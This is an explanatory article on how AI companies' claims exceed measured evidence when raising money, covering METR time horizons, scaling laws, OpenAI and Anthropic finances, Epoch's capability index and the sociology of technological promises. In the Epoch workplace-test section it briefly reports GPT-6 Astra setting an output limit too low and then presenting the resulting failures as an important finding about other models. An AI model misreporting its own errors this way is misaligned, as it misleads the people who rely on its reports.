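# Hype in AI fundraising and publicity: how measured trends are overstated to attract investment

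## What counts as hype, and how AI companies raise money

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the speaker's evidence, whether or not the claims later come true. In artificial intelligence (AI), hype has become a financial question as much as a scientific one, because the companies that build the most capable systems need hundreds of billions of dollars and raise much of it by describing what future systems will do and earn. Part of their case is based on careful measurement.

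AI companies' main product is the model, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. Training means adjusting those numbers, using huge quantities of text and other data, so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train a model and then run it for customers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Models have improved in a fairly regular way as companies put more compute into them, and researchers call the formulas they fit to that improvement scaling laws.

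### One claim at three strengths

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely shared chart of how long a task models can manage. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models attempt a large suite of tasks that people have also done, and METR rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR used to estimate that this horizon doubled every seven months. After METR revised its task suite in 2026, the estimated pace was much faster. *METR Time Horizons* estimates about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

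That result is measured, but it has limits. Progress is clearest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the same capabilities are getting harder to measure.

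In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay that extrapolated from METR's seven-month doubling time. *2026* predicts that AI agents, meaning models that carry out long pieces of work on their own, will reliably complete a day of an expert's work by 2028, a year's work in 2034 and a century's in 2037. The arithmetic is correct, since getting from a day to a century takes about fifteen doublings, which at seven months each last a little under nine years. But the result depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR revised soon after the essay came out. With a four-month doubling time and the same start in 2028, agents would reach a century's work in 2033.

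The same essay, *2026: This is AGI*, also makes the sales statement, promising that "Soon you'll be able to hire an agent." AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly AI that can do whatever a capable person can. The promise goes beyond what METR measured. METR's usual threshold is success half the time, whereas Sequoia writes "reliably", and few employers would keep a worker who failed half their assignments. The essay also generalizes from a particular suite of test tasks to work in general.

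Sequoia's 2028 date for AI completing day-long tasks seems too cautious for software test tasks but could still prove too optimistic for everyday research. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models already complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, two years ahead of Sequoia's date. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

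### Hype, error, fraud and forecast

Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence the speaker had when making it. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, sets a strict standard. The research must be properly designed and reproducible, the results must hold outside the original experiment, and the wording must match what the researchers tested. Under this standard, a company can report a high score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but cannot describe the score as language understanding.

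This test works well for claims about what a model does today but badly for forecasts, because nobody can run a reproducible experiment on what a model will do in 2034. Applied strictly, it would turn every prediction into hype. It is fairer to ask forecasters to name the measured trend they are extending, say how far past the data they are going, and say what could break the trend. Sequoia's essay partly meets these requirements, since its forecast opens with a condition, "If we trace out the exponential", but its title has none.

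Thais also mentions medical-image tools that predict disease in one hospital and may not work in another, an example that helps distinguish hype from error and fraud. Suppose a developer tests such a tool on patients who seem representative and reports its accuracy, but the patients later turn out to have been unusual. This is an error rather than hype, because the claim matched the evidence available, which was bad. A developer who has results from one hospital and advertises the tool for all hospitals is hyping it, even if they sincerely believe the claim. A developer who knows that the tool fails elsewhere and sells it there anyway is committing fraud, or something close to it (legally, fraud also depends on whether a buyer relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result).

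A developer's promise that next year's version will work everywhere is a forecast. If the developer had no basis for it, the promise was hype, even if it later comes true.

Some AI hype is outright deception. Thais cites the Chinese technology company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to exaggerate its performance in marketing. Most disputed claims about AI are less clear-cut, partly because a company may have unpublished test results. Outsiders can usually show only that the public evidence falls short of the claim, not that the speaker had no better evidence.

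The definition also covers dismissals, since a critic who calls AI progress an illusion without looking at the measurements is going beyond the evidence too. *Beyond the AI hype*, a briefing from the European think tank CFG, argues that many sceptical arguments underestimate the technology, but it grants that a high score on a bar exam does not prove that a model can practise law.

### Who puts up the money, and what they can check

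An AI company usually starts raising money by selling new shares to venture capital firms, which buy stakes in private companies and profit if those stakes rise in value. Later funding rounds bring in much larger investors but follow a similar procedure. Managers present results and forecasts, investors ask questions, and the two sides agree on a valuation, which is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares.

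In a recent example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, so investors pushed it down by about a tenth.

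Private investors can try the product, talk to customers and go through past accounts, but they have to take next year's revenue on trust. OpenAI has told them to expect revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, which relays reports from other newspapers. The article also says that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, which puts the earlier forecast at roughly $25 billion. That miss is a reason for caution about the revenue forecast, because a company has far more control over its own spending than over its customers' spending.

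AI companies get compute from chip makers and from cloud companies, which rent out computers in their data centres. Some of these suppliers are also investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) refers to "Big AI's circular economy". The apparent worry is that a supplier buys shares in an AI company, the AI company pays the supplier for computers, and both can point to growth before any outside customer has paid more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners" in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its share sale.

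Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists contracts that include a reported $1.25 billion a month to xAI for compute, a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud, and a chip lease of around $36 billion. Augment is a marketplace for private shares, so it is not a neutral source.

Suppliers can see how heavily an AI company uses the machines it already rents, which most investors cannot. But suppliers also want the order, so they have an incentive to believe the customer's forecast, and they have to persuade their own shareholders and lenders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) at up to $828 billion for 2026. All of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than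 their operations brought in.

A public share offering lets anyone with a brokerage account buy shares in the company. Before the offering, a US company files a prospectus, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft and could go public once the SEC completed its review. The review is not an endorsement, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its amended prospectus that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

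Anthropic's IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail (individual) investors.

Those buyers get more than 400 pages and little chance to question the managers. Even the historical figures take some skill to read. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an accounting loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly all of it from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares. Without that change and several other items, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Both figures are correct, and a patient investor can reconcile them. According to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*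 (Dina, 2026), Anthropic was also likely to present investors with a market of more than $30 trillion, a figure they cannot check in the same way.

### Spending first, earning later

Data centres take years to plan, build and equip, so an AI company has to reserve capacity before it knows how good its next models will be, what rivals will charge, or how many customers will come. OpenAI, for example, projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 in a July presentation, Dina writes.

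Anthropic, by contrast, had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its operations generated cash in the first half of 2026. Its financial risk comes from what it has promised to pay. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put its compute commitments at $518 billion in September. In October, Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts and found that 70% of it was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share whether or not it uses the machines.

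In November, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported a total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, taken from the amended prospectus. This total and the earlier counts do not cover the same items, so part of the rise comes from differences in definition, but the commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

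Anthropic's $895.4 billion in compute payments equals about thirteen years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. But Rijo notes that the payments stretch over roughly two decades, which averages out at $45 billion a year. The schedule is probably less reckless than the total makes it look, although the payments will not fall evenly and compute is not the only cost.

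Forecasting too little demand also costs money. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Since overestimating demand leaves a company paying for idle machines, AI companies have to forecast it.

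However, the trends available for forecasting change quickly. At one point in 2026, 80,000 Hours put Anthropic's annualised revenue growth at 8,400% and noted that, if this continued, revenue would match world economic output in 2028. Rijo's figures imply that revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still nearly fivefold a year, which almost no large company has ever managed, but it implies far lower revenue in 2028.

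The valuations make sense only if a lot of growth is still to come. The figures below come from Dina and Rijo, and the last row divides each valuation by four times the quarter's revenue.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Valuation, early December 2026 | $1.25 trillion (private round, not yet closed) | $1.4 trillion (stock market) |
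| Valuation as a multiple of yearly revenue | about 31 | about 21 |

CFG gave a typical multiple of 12 for software companies and 46 for OpenAI, which then expected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024. Sceptics rightly called the multiple of 46 a bet on enormous growth. OpenAI's revenue then grew, with $35 billion expected for 2026, but its losses also became much larger.

A study of AI hype therefore needs to establish how far the claims of companies and their backers exceed their evidence, and whether the excess brings in money beyond what the real progress would have raised anyway. High valuations do not settle the second question, because investors would pay a great deal for a company whose quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic's had, even if nobody exaggerated. Valuations also do not follow the companies' accounts very closely. OpenAI's valuation is within about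 11% of Anthropic's despite an operating loss more than twenty times as large, and Dina quotes an investor in both companies who told the *Financial Times*: "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

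## What training experiments and capability tests show

The most solid evidence behind AI valuations is a measurement called loss. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Loss is its prediction error, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model with a loss of 1.94 typically gives the right token a probability of e^−1.94, or about one in seven. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or about seven in this example.

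During pretraining, the first stage of training, models learn to predict text. Their prediction error, called loss, falls so regularly that researchers can often forecast a large run's loss from smaller runs.

### Fitting a scaling law

To fit a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then measure each model's loss on text kept out of training. They plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. If the best models at each level of compute fall on a straight line, loss follows a power law, L = a × C^−b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b log C, so the slope of the line is −b. The researchers test the law by extending the line to predict the loss of a much larger model, then training that model.

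Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found three power laws, each of which holds when nothing else limits the model:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10^19 calculations each)

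Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, which is rare in engineering. Four of the ten authors, including Kaplan, later co-founded Anthropic, so some of the people who measured the trends now use them to raise money.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a different formula, in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*:

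L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 represents the part of text that nobody could predict. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little data. The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan's team would have made the model about 5.4 times as large and used 1.9 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann's would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Hoffmann's team, at DeepMind, tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less text with a similar amount of compute.

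Later researchers corrected both papers. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) traced most of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of its count, which distorted the results for small models. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed DeepMind's data from its published charts and found that the 2022 formula fit the data poorly. Their refit raised the formula's constant from 1.69 to 1.82 and changed its other numbers. They also found that DeepMind's reported error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

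These corrections changed the recommended way to train a good model, but not the main finding that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. The exact numbers are less certain. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites a survey which found that scaling laws are generally hard to reproduce and depend on the formula, the training set-up and the fitting method.

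### What ten times the compute buys

With Kaplan's scaling exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.891). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

| Compute | Loss (start = 100) | Points removed by the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | |
| 10× | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100× | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000× | 70.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000× | 63.1 | 7.7 |

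The results in this table can honestly be called either reliable progress or diminishing returns. To an engineer who thinks in multiples, progress looks steady because every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11%, with no sign of a limit. But an investor pays in dollars, and each improvement costs far more than the last. If the first run costs $10 million and the price of compute stays fixed, the first step costs an extra $90 million, or about $8 million per point of loss. The last step costs an extra $90 billion, or nearly $12 billion per point.

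DeepMind's formula predicts even smaller gains from compute. It puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, and more compute can shrink only the last two terms. Even an infinitely large model trained on infinite data would have a loss just 13% lower, or about 8% lower with Besiroglu's corrected numbers.

But neither calculation shows whether the spending is worthwhile. Chips get cheaper, and a scaling law describes one way of building models, so a better method can lower the whole curve. A small fall in loss can also be worth a lot. If a model already predicts grammar and common facts well, most of the remaining error is on harder material, such as the next line of a proof, and improvement there may be what customers will pay for.

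### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but customers care about whether it can complete tasks. Lourie's team re-examined 46 tasks that earlier researchers had used to study how performance changes as loss falls. Performance followed a simple curve that researchers could extend to larger models on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

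The trends also depended on seemingly minor experimental choices. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure loss on some common text. When Lourie and colleagues used general web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on the C4 collection. When they used computer code instead, the order reversed. On another test, CommonsenseQA, one research group's models improved smoothly, while the scores of another group's models rose and fell.

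The 39% figure comes from one earlier project's models and tasks and may not hold for others. Lourie's team grants that better measurement could make more tasks predictable. In one project, a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend only because the project's models covered too narrow a range of loss. There is also evidence that loss tracks ability fairly well under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss and pretraining data have matching capabilities, even when their size and architecture differ. But companies change their data often, so an outsider can seldom assume that two models were trained on the same data.

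Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead Cohere's research lab, argues more broadly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She points to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. These examples show that better methods and data can substitute for size, but they do not show that extra compute is useless, because the small models might also improve if scaled up. Hooker also has a commercial interest, as she co-founded Adaption Labs, a start-up betting on alternatives to scale.

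Anthropic has given her argument some support. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations each to train, often far fewer. These included models that set new records. Anthropic needs much more compute than this for experiments and for serving customers, but its progress in 2026 evidently did not depend on ever-larger single training runs.

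### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

After pretraining, companies train models further with reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which had learned through RL to write out its reasoning at length before answering.

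OpenAI's launch charts for o1 showed its accuracy on a mathematics contest rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for RL training or for thinking. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by about the same factor. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for thinking time whenever somebody asks a question.

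RL also gives a model less to learn from than pretraining, which corrects it at every token. An RL attempt may run to thousands of tokens and end in a single pass or fail. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how RL scales. Performance followed an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, which was higher for some training recipes than others. They could predict the result of a large run from smaller ones. RL scaling can therefore be predictable too, but an investor would be wrong to expect it to continue like a power law.

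The shift to RL makes loss a poor guide to the finished model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out RL entirely. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's loss figures and suggested that companies use them to set common limits on development. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan also objected that companies can shift the number by changing their training or the test format, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more RL, which may be riskier.

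His comparison of OpenAI models shows how far loss and ability can diverge. The figures below come from oaoage, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index described later.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses. However, GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 3% lower, which suggests that small improvements in loss also matter.

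The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* had earlier accused AI companies of advertising new reasoning abilities while playing down the end of rapid growth in pretraining. OpenAI's figures support the claim about pretraining in its own case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. OpenAI published these figures only in November 2026, after loss had started falling again, so investors could not consult them during the stall. But AI kept improving during that time, because RL and longer thinking continued to raise scores.

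In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's internal code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

The new line is a poor basis for long-range forecasts. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast decline should slow once the company has caught up. The measurement may also be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. It also changed how its models split text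 into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that.

The broad capability measures do not show the same break in 2026. METR's researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note of 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which next-token loss would not capture. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's loss stayed flat while abilities grew, then fell sharply without an equally sharp rise in abilities, so a chart of loss is a weak basis for forecasting what a product will do.

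### METR's time horizon

Tests of finished models avoid this problem by measuring abilities directly. The best known is METR's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates it. The version in the paper has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, and averages how long the successful attempts took. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get enough valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

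Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times. METR fits a curve for the model's probability of success, p, on a task that takes people a time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A better model has a higher α, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon, about a fifth of the 50% horizon if β is 0.6.

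Understanding AI's timeline starts with GPT-3.5 at 30 seconds, followed by GPT-4 at 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. The time doubled about five and a half times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about once every five months. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at around 12 hours.

A 12-hour horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the model works on it. It also doesn't mean that the model can take over any 12-hour job. METR warns that its human testers start each task with little background, while an employee who knows the company's code would finish sooner.

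Equal multiples on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easier range, so it looks more impressive on the chart than it should. This does not apply to the later rise from o1 to GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian accept that the growth is exponential, and point out that METR's fitting procedure does not use release dates and so could not have created the trend.

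*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested another weakness, which is that METR treats human task times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times made the error ranges for the horizons 14% wider. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.9 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that shifts all the points together does not change the slope of the trend.

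One of these corrections is evidence against the idea that METR overstates AI's abilities. METR leaves out people who failed a task, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, the horizons rose by 28–47%. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the doubling time could also be wrong, but only METR has the data to check this.

The bigger doubt is whether the results hold for work outside the test. Newsroom America reports that in November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one where models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Naam found a gap between METR's chart and AI companies' own records, and it is even wider for the best models as of 1 September. His extrapolation gives them a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate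 and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes. This probably overstates the gap, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from another index, not METR's tests, and because real work includes requests that no one could complete. Even a gap a tenth as large would matter a great deal to a company planning to replace staff.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Some benchmarks are harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch uses a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, rather than a plain average. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a × (θ − b)), where θ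 is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

Epoch's scale is arbitrary, since Epoch chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same.

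Small score differences between companies' models mean little. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an Epoch AI error range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Scores also change when Epoch adds results. Lee reports a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) report 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Those two points represent around six weeks of progress, based on the roughly fourteen months it took to get from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

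The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. GPT-6 Astra led overall in Lee's comparison, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164, so either company could have truthfully advertised a lead. Some of the tests are also poor. In October, Mantell and Stewart announced Epoch's verdicts on four benchmarks, three of which it judged flawed.

The index is more reliable as a measure of the overall trend. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. In a later study, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted results up to six months ahead. It found that progress had accelerated on ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

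The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. It also has little data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on coding and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

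In Epoch's comparison of growth curves, several accelerating curves fitted any one measure about as well as the best one, so the data cannot establish a precise rate of growth. The candidates included a pair of straight lines and a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. They look similar over the past few years but imply very different prospects for a company in 2030, so a fundraiser can pick the steepest without misreporting any data.

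Even the acceleration has more than one possible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, has since noted that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. On this account, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. Its recent growth would then be a one-time change of pace, and weaker evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development.

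Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that no such scale exists for capability. METR's chart illustrates the problem, because time horizons grow exponentially when measured in hours and linearly when measured in doublings. The objection applies equally to promoters and sceptics. Customers can still check claims about concrete tasks, such as whether a model can now fix a given type of software bug, because those claims don't depend on such a scale.

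### Benchmark scores and usable work

Epoch has also tested whether models can do its own employees' jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output by the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

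This does not mean AI could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision, and the points the models earned may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who knew the subject had to catch the mistake, and the time spent checking reduces the value of the AI's help.

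Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks make models look more useful than Epoch's test does. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do instead of by human standards, and companies sometimes train for the test. But Epoch's test understates usefulness in one respect, because a test that removes the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing failure on the rest. Epoch dropped a task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

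*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the newer models tested in November also failed to meet the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on the capabilities index. Epoch is a single employer with a small set of tasks, so the 17-point gap may not carry over to other workplaces. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious drawback if a company wants to use AI to check AI output.

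## Theories of why overstatement pays

Few investors can run a test like Epoch's before investing in an AI company, so they depend heavily on the company's promises. Sociologists have studied what such promises do for a new technology, and economists have studied when buyers should believe them. Both give reasons why overstatement can pay, even when the speaker is sincere and the listener knows that founders exaggerate.

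### Promises come before products

A new technology needs money, staff and sometimes new laws before anyone can show that it works, so its backers have to recruit supporters with promises about the future. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) calls such promises crucial to ventures whose practical value is unproven. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) uses the same term for the whole field.

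Sociologists in this field call promises about the future performative, meaning that they change what people do now. Studying biotechnology in *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) concluded that early promises are almost bound to exceed what follows, because they compete with rival promises for the same allies and money. The people these promises attract then reassure one another. Engineers join because there is money, investors pay because good engineers have joined, and regulators accommodate an industry that seems to be emerging. Patrick Sheehan, a sociologist whom Sassoon profiles in *Silicon Valley and the Myth of the Next Big Thing*, studies how hype also motivates start-up employees to keep working when success is uncertain.

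*On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (Budde, Alkemade and Hekkert, 2015) compared hybrid and fuel-cell cars and found that carmakers and others have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation depends on new infrastructure. A hybrid can use an ordinary petrol station, but a fuel-cell car needs hydrogen stations, which nobody will build unless they expect the cars to come. AI companies need data centres and power supplies on a huge scale, so by this reasoning they are likely to promise a great deal.

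The sociologist Harro van Lente described a "promise-requirement cycle" in which promises keep attracting money after the first round of funding. In Audétat's (2022) account of the cycle, in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, a promise first gives a project some time and protection. Funders then require a concrete result, which can be far from the original promise as long as it convinces them to pay for another round. When a project fails, nobody has to answer for the promise, except in rare cases such as the proven fraud at Theranos, a blood-testing company. Audétat also notes that some fields keep their funding without ever delivering.

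The cycle can end abruptly. Van Lente found that promoters often have to promise more as problems mount, until they can't continue. Brown saw this in British research on transplanting animal organs into people. One regulator recalled that success had seemed "just around the corner". Then the drug company Novartis withdrew its money from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, as leaks emerged about concealed negative findings. Bigger promises can therefore come from a project in trouble as well as a successful one.

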